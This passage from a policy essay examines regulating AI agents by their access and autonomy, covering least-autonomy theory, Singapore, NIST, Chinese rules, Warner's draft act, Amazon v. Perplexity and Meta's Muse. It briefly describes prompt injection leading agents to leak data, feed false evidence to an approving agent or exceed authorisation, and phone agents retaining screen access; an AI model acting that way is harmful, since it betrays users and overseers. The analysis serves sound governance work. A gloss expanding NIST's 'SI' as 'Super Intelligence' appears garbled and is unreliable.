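Some permission systems therefore use information flow control, which tracks where data goes instead of checking each action separately. The system labels each tool and each piece of data as public or private, and allows public data to go to any tool but private data to go only to private tools. Maria's agent could then read the customer list and write to strangers, but could not include anything from the list in those messages. The labels are hard to get right. Michael and Roesner found that users of these systems can often label their own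 request but not the tools or the outside data, so someone else has to decide what counts as private.

### The theory of least autonomy

Permissions can also combine across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege doesn't account for this because it covers only what each agent can access. He proposes a further principle, least autonomy, which covers what an agent could do by combining its permissions with those of other agents it can influence. "Autonomy" in this sense is closer to access than to working without a person's approval.

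Parisel first arranges a company's systems in a tree, with divisions at the top, departments below them, and individual files and tools at the bottom. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. For sensitive resources with F = 1.75, two items in the same finance department, where D = 2, are about 0.05 apart. An item in finance and one in engineering, where D = 1, are about 0.22 apart. If they have nothing in common except the company itself, D = 0 and the distance is about 0.88.

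He then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. The company chooses how far apart the permissions involved must be in the tree for the arrow to count. An agent's reach includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows.

A company satisfies least autonomy if no agent's reach spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every arrow, and no group of agents can combine their permissions in certain forbidden ways. For example, an agent must not be able to influence the agent that approves its own access.

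Parisel's illustrative example includes such a case. One agent requests access to a restricted release and writes the evidence for a review. Another reads the evidence and decides whether to grant access. Both agents stay well within the distance limit of 0.5, and each permission has an obvious purpose. But if the requesting agent makes a mistake or follows a hidden instruction, it can give the deciding agent false evidence. Auditors have long worried about a similar problem with employees who can influence the approval of their own expenses.

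Parisel's theory is a persuasive warning, but it is unproven as a tool, since Parisel offers a constructed example and no test in a real company. To use it, a company would have to describe its whole hierarchy, label what is sensitive and choose the thresholds, and the analysis would be only as good as those choices. The analysis also ignores the order of events, so it might flag a combination that could never happen in practice.

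Parisel's measure could also miss the simplest leak. He acknowledges that it assigns a distance of zero to any two actions on the same resource. Reading a mailbox and sending from it would therefore have a distance of zero, although together they are enough to leak a private message to a stranger. He presents least autonomy as an addition to existing controls, and for a single email assistant, information flow control seems more useful than least autonomy.

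An access rule written as a list of permitted tools would miss risky combinations, both of tools within one agent and of agents connected to one another. A better rule would restrict combinations directly. For example, it could require a person's approval before an agent that has read outside content sends private data to a new recipient. Software could enforce this, but an inspector would need to know how the company's agents connect to one another, which a list of each agent's tools doesn't show.

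### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has given companies more detailed advice than most on how to limit agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to give agents "only the minimum tools and data access needed" for their tasks. For instance, a coding assistant may not need web search if it already has up-to-date documentation. Agents can do risky work, such as running code, in isolated environments with limited access to networks and data.

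IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, which the company may need to tie to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The company should require human approval at important points, such as before the agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment, and regularly check that this oversight still works.

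The risk factors listed in IMDA's framework support premise 3. They include the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. IMDA treats these mainly as affecting how severe the harm could be, and autonomy as affecting how likely it is. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include training compute or a model's test scores.

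IMDA also addresses combined permissions by recommending taint tracing, in which a company maps its agents' workflows to see where untrusted data could travel. It acknowledges that most current authorisation systems give fixed permissions to a single user, whereas an agent may need permissions that change during a task, serve several people with different rights, or create further agents to help it.

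None of these measures is binding. IMDA writes that companies "should consider" them and calls them emerging best practices. The ministry, MDDI, also describes the framework as guidance in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

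Singapore updated its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 20 May 2026 without changing the framework's purpose. The update added advice and case studies on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and people's tendency to trust automation too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). More than 60 companies had given feedback, MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports. This suggests that companies find the advice workable, though it doesn't show how many follow it.

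### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance, is at a much earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which outlines a possible project to adapt existing identity and access standards for agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks companies and government bodies how to identify agents, verify those identities and control what agents do inside an organisation's systems.

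A company can't set access rules for Maria's agent unless its systems can tell the agent apart from Maria. If the agent logs in as her, it has all of her access, and the logs don't show which of them sent a message.

NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received, but it is still asking for more. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), NIST says the feedback will help it decide whether the project is feasible and what its scope should be. The project might produce a technical demonstration or practical guidelines. The concept paper imposes no duties, and companies could ignore any eventual guidelines unless a law or contract required them to comply.

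## Consent from users and from the services an agent enters

A company can set the rules for an agent that works only in its own inbox and files, but consumer agents mostly work in systems that belong to somebody else. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a Chinese commentary on controlling agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for no more than 5,000 yuan. The user has agreed, but the airline, the payment service and the bank haven't, and any of them might refuse to deal with the agent.

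An agent needs permission from both the user it acts for and each service it enters. An access rule could require either permission or both. A law could also forbid services from refusing agents, which would widen agents' access.

### What the user decides

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions, a policy on AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Users must be able to know about the agent's own decisions and have the final say over them, and the agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

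The Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which category. For a shopping agent, the division might look like this:

| Kind of decision | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Signing a credit agreement |
| Needs the user's authorisation | Paying for an order |
| Left to the agent | Comparing prices |

This approach classifies decisions instead of agents, which avoids some of the trouble with autonomy levels. The bookkeeper's payment agent, for example, could schedule routine payments itself, ask about large ones, and have no power to add a new supplier.

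The user's final say is harder to apply, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. She has a final say over these only if the agent asks her beforehand, so they belong in one of the first two categories. But if too many actions need approval, she may stop reading the requests. Huxiu suggests that people should be able to take over before an action with serious consequences, interrupt a task, reverse mistakes, and withdraw a single ability from the agent. If a payment goes wrong, for instance, the user could freeze the agent's payments and let it carry on with other work.

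The user also has to express her authorisation in a form that software can check. In Huxiu's version, it names the person, the agent and the task, sets a budget, allows payments but prohibits contracts, and expires on Friday. It also limits how many times the agent can pass the task on to other agents. An agent that receives the task can never have more authority than the agent that delegated it, which Huxiu writes as:

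Authority(child) ⊆ Authority(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the user's agent can spend 5,000 yuan, a payment agent that it calls can spend at most 5,000. But the rule applies to each agent separately, so three payment agents could each spend 5,000 yuan without breaking it. To keep the total within 5,000 yuan, they would also have to draw on one shared budget.

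### Stricter treatment for sensitive sectors

The Opinions divide agents into tiers by where people use them and what effects they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own authority decide which uses are allowed. They can require companies to file their agents with the government, have them tested, and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules, and industry self-regulation.

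Geopolitechs expects the strict tier to include agents that manage financial risk, help diagnose patients, or assist courts and government offices. A company selling such an agent would need evidence that it is safe, as well as a capable model. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

The tiers depend mainly on use, so they support only part of the case for regulating by autonomy and access. An office assistant that reads a company's inbox and writes to strangers would probably fall in the lower tier, even though it could leak private data if someone emailed it a hidden instruction. A hospital agent that only drafts appointment reminders might face stricter rules despite having much less access. Regulators could correct for this by considering an agent's permissions when they assess its "potential impacts", but the policy doesn't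 require them to.

In a published interview about the policy, an official at the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, attributed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. This is official support for premise 3, that these two factors determine how much harm an agent can do.

### The legal force of China's policies

The Opinions are a policy document directing government bodies to research rules, develop standards and build a system of tiers. They contain no start date or fines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the government's website, calls them guidelines. Some accounts of the Opinions include the date 15 July 2026, which appears to belong to separate Chinese rules on human-like AI services.

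The Opinions also list 19 kinds of agent use that the government wants to encourage. An earlier policy from the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. This target gives the government a reason to avoid rules that would make most agents useless.

Some agents go through procedures that predate the Opinions. In September 2026, China's internet regulator announced that phone assistants from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun had completed filing under the country's interim rules on generative AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

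A single filing may not cover later changes to an agent. In one of Huxiu's examples, an agent can only read email one morning, but a week later it has gained enough tools to make payments. A user who agreed to the first version has not necessarily agreed to the later ones.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, lists agents' risks separately and covers their design, deployment, instructions, planning, use of tools, memory, output and retirement, according to Huxiu. This gives companies more opportunities to check an agent than a single review before release. But a list of risks doesn't establish who must consent when an agent gains a new tool.

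On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and a state research institute, published a pact containing eight commitments on AI agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the signatories promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, and cut them off when they behave abnormally. They also promise to let different companies' agents work together through open interfaces, with clear rules on who authorised a task and who is responsible for it.

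The pact preserves users' final control only over "important matters", while the Opinions give users the final say over an agent's own decisions. The pact's narrower promise is easier to keep, since few users would want to review every price comparison. But the pact is self-regulation, which the Opinions had encouraged, and the companies can decide what counts as important.

### The phone that apps refused

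China has also had an unusually public dispute about permission from the service. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. The agent could read the screen and tap it as a user would, so it could operate apps whose makers had never agreed to work with it.

*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that within days, many of China's biggest apps blocked the phone, including the shopping site Taobao, its sister payment service Alipay, and WeChat, the messaging app that people in China also use for payments and bookings. WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls.

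Banks resisted the phone too, because they couldn't tell the agent's actions from the customer's. This created openings for fraud and hacking. A bank that can't recognise an agent also can't set a lower payment limit for it. It can block the whole device, but that also blocks customers who want to tap the buttons themselves.

Users also complained. One found that a bank balance on the Doubao phone was visible on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. Presumably the user had meant to let the agent help with the phone and did not expect this.

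Other phone agents took an approach similar to ByteDance's. A Chinese research institute tested six phones with agents and found that the agents used accessibility features, which exist to help disabled people operate a phone. These features let an agent read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and tap or swipe without notifying the user. Some of the phones switched the features off after the task, but others left them on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

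Sacks reports that people in the Chinese industry thought regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding how to intervene.

### China's notice on devices with built-in agents

On 6 November 2026, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with preinstalled agents. The technology news site ITHome published the notice's four main tasks, which cover almost the entire life cycle of a device.

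Before a device can connect to the telecoms network, it must pass tests, which now include checking that its agent works properly with the device. The companies must also assess the risk of fraud. Agents' developers are supposed to manage permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks, and to show users which devices and operating systems they have tested. Each agent should have a unique identity code based on national standards.

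A manufacturer that wants to upgrade the agent on phones already in use must first send the ministry a plan, including which users will receive the upgrade and how it will protect their data. It must submit a report afterwards. The upgraded service can formally launch only after the ministry has consulted experts and sought comments. This partly solves the problem of an agent that changes after its first review, though an agent might also gain access without an upgrade when a user connects it to a new account.

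The notice also requires app stores to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Agents must not force access to an app whose developer hasn't agreed. App stores must also check that the agents they offer have passed compatibility tests, and give developers a deadline to fix problems or remove their agents.

Under this rule, Doubao's agent could not operate WeChat against Tencent's wishes, even if the user had authorised it. The default also favours the app, because silence counts as refusal. But a single declaration does not let a service allow some actions and refuse others. An airline might let agents look up flights but not cancel bookings, and a bank might let them read a balance but not transfer money. These services would need separate permissions for separate actions.

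The notice is stronger evidence than Singapore's framework or the US bank regulator's guide for the forecast that regulation is moving towards access. It applies to devices because they contain an agent, whatever the model's size or test scores, and the ministry can enforce parts of it through network approval. It also restricts where an agent may operate. But much of it concerns compatibility and fraud, and the ministry was already approving telecoms devices before it turned to agents.

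### A US proposal to make platforms admit agents

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed almost the opposite rule for large platforms. On 29 June 2026, he released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Goodman (2026) describes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* as the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents. The act would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to provide an interface through which a user's chosen agent could work, on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

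For example, an Amazon customer could choose an outside agent to manage her purchases. If she preferred Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, the company would have to make sure that Alexa served her interests instead of Amazon's.

The draft attaches conditions to this right of entry. The user must expressly authorise the agent, with a limited scope, and be able to revoke the authorisation. The agent's provider must register it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agent would have to:

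- protect the user's data;
- keep real-time records of its actions and let the user see them;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing her foreseeable harm, or going against her directions and reasonable expectations;
- get her express permission, which she can revoke, before handing authority to another agent.

Independent bodies could certify that an agent met these duties. A court would then presume that the agent had complied unless the other side proved otherwise.

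Goodman compares the proposal to earlier rules that opened up telephone networks. In 1968, the Federal Communications Commission required telephone monopolies to let customers attach devices made by other companies. Later rules let customers keep their number when they changed provider. These changes encouraged competition, but unlike a telephone, an AI agent can spend its owner's money and read messages from strangers.

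Goodman also doubts that even a willing provider can fully control its agent. Registration with the FTC won't stop a hidden instruction from making a certified agent buy the wrong product. A workable law would need to let platforms suspend agents that behave dangerously, and someone would have to check that platforms didn't use this power against competitors. The EU has had difficulty enforcing similar duties under its Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with other companies' products.

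Warner's draft is entirely about agents' access, but whether it covers a platform depends on how many customers the platform has, much as coverage under the state AI laws depends on revenue. The user's consent and the agent's registration determine which agents a covered platform has to admit.

The draft is weak evidence of where US law is going. Senators release discussion drafts to get comments, and Congress never adopted Warner's 2019 proposal to let people run independent services on top of their social media feeds.

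### Amazon v. Perplexity

Congress has no bill to vote on, but US courts are deciding whether a website can keep out an agent sent by its customer. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser. The assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, browse and buy things at the user's request. According to Amazon, Perplexity didn't identify the assistant as an agent and ignored repeated requests to stop.

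Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It could cite a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

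In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon during the lawsuit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity, regardless of what customers had permitted. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the service. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

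On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes:

1. The user gives the assistant a task in her own browser.
2. The browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
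4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go next.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as her tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, agreed with the decision on legal and technical grounds (EFF).

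The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the evidence it had, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It also noted that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Treating the agent as the user's tool protects the agent's developer, but may leave the user responsible for breaking a website's terms.

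It could also make the law depend on engineering details. If an agent ran in the cloud and contacted Amazon from its developer's servers, a court could reach a different conclusion about who accessed the site, even if the agent did the same shopping for the same customer.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

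At a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon can now try to prove those claims, but the court hasn't decided whether they are true.

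The three approaches give different people the power to decide whether an agent gets in.

| | China's device notice | Warner's draft | US case law so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the service refuse? | Yes, unless its developer has agreed | Large platforms must admit agents on fair terms | Amazon can use its terms of service and technical blocks; other claims are undecided |
| How does the service identify the agent? | Identity code | Registration with the FTC | No settled rule |
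| Status | Ministry notice | Discussion draft | Lawsuit continuing |

### Refusals that protect data and exclude competitors

Amazon can keep agents out without winning in court. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the services Muse could use. Users saw a message stating that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted.

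According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, seemed to capture and store customers' credentials, and scraped account data. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods and uses them from secure storage. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their history.

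The complaints about identity and credentials concern security, and Meta could address them by labelling Muse's visits and letting an outside expert inspect its storage. But Meta could resolve the complaint about personalisation only by making Muse less independent, because an agent that chooses products for the user has to bypass some of Amazon's recommendations. Amazon also has a commercial interest in what customers see. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, quotes Perplexity's argument that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

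The Chinese dispute had the same mixture of motives. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", according to Sacks. WeChat's owner, Tencent, could lose traffic and data if people used its services through ByteDance's agent. A commercial motive like this is a reason to check a security claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, and the agent's access to the whole screen was a real security problem.

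A regulator could test a service's refusal by looking at how the service treats its own agent. If Amazon let Alexa make purchases with the same access it denied Muse, Amazon would need to show that Muse was less secure. The regulator could also ask whether the service has stated what an outside agent must do to get access, and whether it refuses only dangerous actions or all of them. Huxiu compares the problem to app stores' control over which apps people can install, and calls for rules that outsiders can verify and developers can appeal against.

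Identification makes this harder, because services can use it either to oversee agents or to exclude them. A bank can apply lower limits to an agent that identifies itself, but a shop can also block it. Developers whose agents get blocked whenever they identify themselves have an incentive to disguise them as ordinary users. Lawmakers who want honest identification therefore probably need to offer something in return, such as the right of entry in Warner's draft. A right of entry without identification would be worse for banks, which would have to accept agents they couldn't recognise.

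China's notice creates identity codes but lets app developers decide whether to admit agents. This protects apps from intrusive agents, but it could also help the largest app companies keep out new competitors. The November pact, whose signatories include Tencent and Alibaba, promises open interfaces but isn't binding. Warner's draft, by contrast, limits the power of large platforms, but it depends on certifiers being able to tell which agents are safe.

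Under either system, someone has to judge whether an agent's security is good enough, so premise 4 is only partly right. A lawmaker can easily specify that an agent must have the service's permission, and the service can enforce that rule by blocking the agent, but specifying when the service may refuse is much harder.

### Data about people who never agreed

Even if both the user and the service consent, an agent may read information about people who have not. An Amazon account, for example, can contain the names and addresses of relatives who received presents. If an assistant sends screenshots to its developer's servers, the screenshots may include those details.

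Shared conversations are a more serious case. If one member of a ten-person group chat asks an agent to summarise it, the agent reads messages from nine other people, who may not know the agent exists. Sacks reports that the Doubao phone raised this issue in China. Whatever Tencent's motives, WeChat's block kept the agent from reading such messages. But if Tencent signed a declaration admitting agents, the other nine people still wouldn't have been asked for their consent.

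The duties Goodman lists from Warner's draft are duties an agent owes its user. They would stop the agent from selling the user's data for its own benefit, but they don't give the user's friends a say in what the agent reads. Data-protection law may give those friends rights that don't depend on what the user or the platform has agreed to.

The user's consent can also be weak. According to Sacks, Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, warns that people seeking convenience unknowingly give a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar, argues that an agent's autonomy makes it impossible to know in advance what it will use the information for. He proposes consent that changes as the agent's use of data changes, but accepts that constant pop-up boxes wouldn't work.

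Users may also find it hard to tell whether a company has respected their choices. In November 2026, Comet users filed a proposed class action alleging that the browser collected their browsing histories and sent them to Perplexity even after they had opted out (Kim (2026), in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*). The claims are unproven.

A well-designed interface could reduce the exposure of other people's data without asking each of them for consent. If a shopping agent wants to know when a parcel will arrive, the shop can send it the date without showing it the rest of the account, whereas an agent that reads the screen sees everything on the page. Platforms that refuse to offer interfaces may push developers towards reading screens, which is an argument for requiring platforms to offer them. Interfaces help less with group chats, where the user wants the agent to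 read other people's messages.

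## Existing law on personal data and high-risk activities

Data-protection law in the UK and the EU already gives the nine other people in the group chat some protection. It applies to a company that processes their personal data, whatever the size of its model. Several other laws that predate agents also apply based on what a company does or the purpose it sells a product for, so they can cover agents without mentioning them.

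| Law | Trigger | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data-protection law | Processing personal data | An agent reads an email from the user's sister |
| UK financial law | Carrying out a regulated activity | An agent arranges a loan |
| UK consumer law | Dealing with consumers as a business | A shop's agent misleads a customer about refunds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Intended use in a listed field | A company sells an agent for ranking job applicants |

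If these laws work well for agents, lawmakers may not need a new trigger based on autonomy or access. A regulator's warning about agents may also just be a reminder of an existing duty rather than a sign that regulation is changing. The UK is a good place to look for this difference because its regulators had to respond to one very popular agent in November 2026.

### Meta's Muse arrives in the UK

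The UK has no general AI law, and ministers have mostly left AI to existing regulators. In their letter *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, cabinet ministers Kendall and Kyle asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI and report on their progress every year. In March 2026, Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the government was unlikely to include an AI bill in its next legislative programme.

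Four regulators coordinate their work on digital products through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the ICO enforces data-protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety.

Consumer agents came sooner than the ICO might have expected. In its January 2026 announcement, *AI'll get that!*, the ICO predicted that personal shopping agents might arrive within five years. Meta launched Muse in the UK ten months later, on 24 November. People had already downloaded it more than 10 million times since its US launch in September, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026).

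The regulators published two joint documents shortly before the launch. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement of 30 October, covers how existing law applies to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators welcome such agents but worry about fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. The regulators want businesses to consider how people give an agent permission to act, and how to disclose any commercial interest behind its recommendations.

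On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the Minister for AI and two other ministers (DRCF, 2026). According to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), they expect companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements. They also want to hear early from banks, phone companies and other businesses that plan commercial deals with an agent's provider.

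Three of the regulators made statements on the day Muse launched. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, announced that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after several weeks of talks, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The CMA would now examine how Muse works in practice. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, announced in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology and users' experience as Muse develops. The FCA's statement didn't name Meta or any other company.

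Meta had good reason to cooperate. Consumer law covers an agent's conduct in the same way as a person's, and a company can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*). The changes that the CMA and ICO announced concern Meta's contract with its users and its reports to a regulator, but they don't limit what Muse can access.

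Meta decides most of those limits itself. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse asks for approval before every purchase. For some other tasks, the user can let it act without asking each time and choose how long the permission lasts. A separate security agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. Requiring approval for purchases fits what many people seem to want. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order.

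Some of Muse's other defaults are less cautious. If a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts are in the same Accounts Centre, Muse connects to them automatically. A setting that lets Meta use people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI is also on by default, although Meta removes details such as names and excludes interactions that contain private messages. Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the ICO, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO expects companies to build in privacy "by design and default". Malcolm also advises users to start with limited access and check the default settings.

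An agent's settings don't fully show what it does. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) relays a Reuters report about problems that Meta employees had raised. Muse reminded one employee to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and another received a message containing random bank balances. Most of the problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. An inspector who only read Muse's list of permissions might not have found the bug, so the ICO has good reason to keep monitoring the product after launch.

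### Giving an agent access to an inbox

Suppose a shopping agent can look up Daniel's orders at a few shops. Its developer then adds a feature that reads his email to find delivery dates and refund offers. The model is the same, and the developer would describe the agent's purpose the same way. But Daniel's inbox also contains messages from people who have never used the agent, including one from his sister Ana about her medical tests.

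The Legal 500 advises companies to consider four questions before they give an AI agent access to personal data: what data the agent needs, what lawful basis they have for processing it, how they will inform the people affected, and whether they need a new or updated impact assessment.

The UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law, lets a company process personal data only on certain legal grounds. Daniel can consent to the use of his own data but not Ana's. The law exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so Daniel can read Ana's message himself, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes it for him.

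The developer would therefore probably rely on the legal ground of "legitimate interests". It would need a legitimate purpose and a real need for the data, and Ana's interests must not outweigh its own. Finding a parcel is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't require Ana's test results. Health information also has extra protection, and legitimate interests alone can't justify processing it. But an agent that opens every message to check whether it is relevant will read Ana's results before it can ignore them.

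A narrower design would avoid most of this. The UK GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data its purpose requires. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* describes how a March 2026 DRCF paper applies this principle to agents, which should see data on a "need-to-know basis", as employees do. Daniel's agent could use a search tool that returns only messages from shops where he has bought something, so it would never open Ana's email.

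Data minimisation is similar to least privilege, but it is already binding law in the UK, where it has in effect limited access to personal data since before companies sold AI agents. Its weakness is that the limit depends on the company's purpose. Muse, for example, can alert the user to anything important in a connected inbox, which it can't do by reading only messages from shops. The broader the service a company offers, the more access it can justify, so the principle is weakest for the general assistants that have the most access. However, the law requires a specific purpose, and the ICO could decide that looking for "anything important" is too vague.

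Informing correspondents is harder still. A company that obtains personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person within a month. If Daniel's inbox contains messages from 800 people, the developer might have to send 800 notices, including one telling his sister Ana, who has never dealt with the company, that it is reading his email. The law makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as long as the company protects them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Many agent developers will presumably try to rely on this exception.

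Meta says that when it processes information from outside sources about people who don't use Muse, it doesn't link that information to any Meta account or store it in a way that lets Meta reasonably identify whom it belongs to. This would help prevent Meta from building a profile of Ana, but could also make it harder for her to find out what Meta had processed about her. Muse's users can tell it to forget a particular person, but Ana would have to ask Daniel to do that. Arnold expects the "wider public", as well as users, to be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, but it is hard to see how Ana could control something she doesn't know about.

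The law also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. In it, the company describes the planned processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before starting. Daniel's developer may have already assessed the order look-up, but that assessment wouldn't cover his inbox.

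A good assessment would consider the agent's permissions together. If an agent can read email and write to anyone, prompt injection could make it forward Ana's test results. Muse lets users grant permission to read email without permission to send it, which prevents the agent from forwarding the results by email.

The ICO hasn't settled how all of this applies to agents. Malcolm acknowledges that changing permissions over time may create security risks, and that people may not understand the risks of the actions they authorise. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, after a call for evidence that closed in November. Until then, developers have to comply with the law without knowing exactly how the ICO will interpret it.

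Privacy regulators in other countries are working on the same problem. In the week of Muse's UK launch, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on "Privacy-protective agentic AI", which Malcolm says the ICO co-sponsored. The resolution suggests that the authorities think agents deserve separate attention, but the Assembly can't make law, and each authority still has to enforce its own country's law.

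### When an update changes the legal position

The Legal 500 points out that an update can change which rules apply even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. The update might give the agent a new source of data, let it take a new kind of action, or reduce human oversight, all of which change its access or autonomy. Existing law can therefore require a company to examine access and autonomy, although neither triggers the law.

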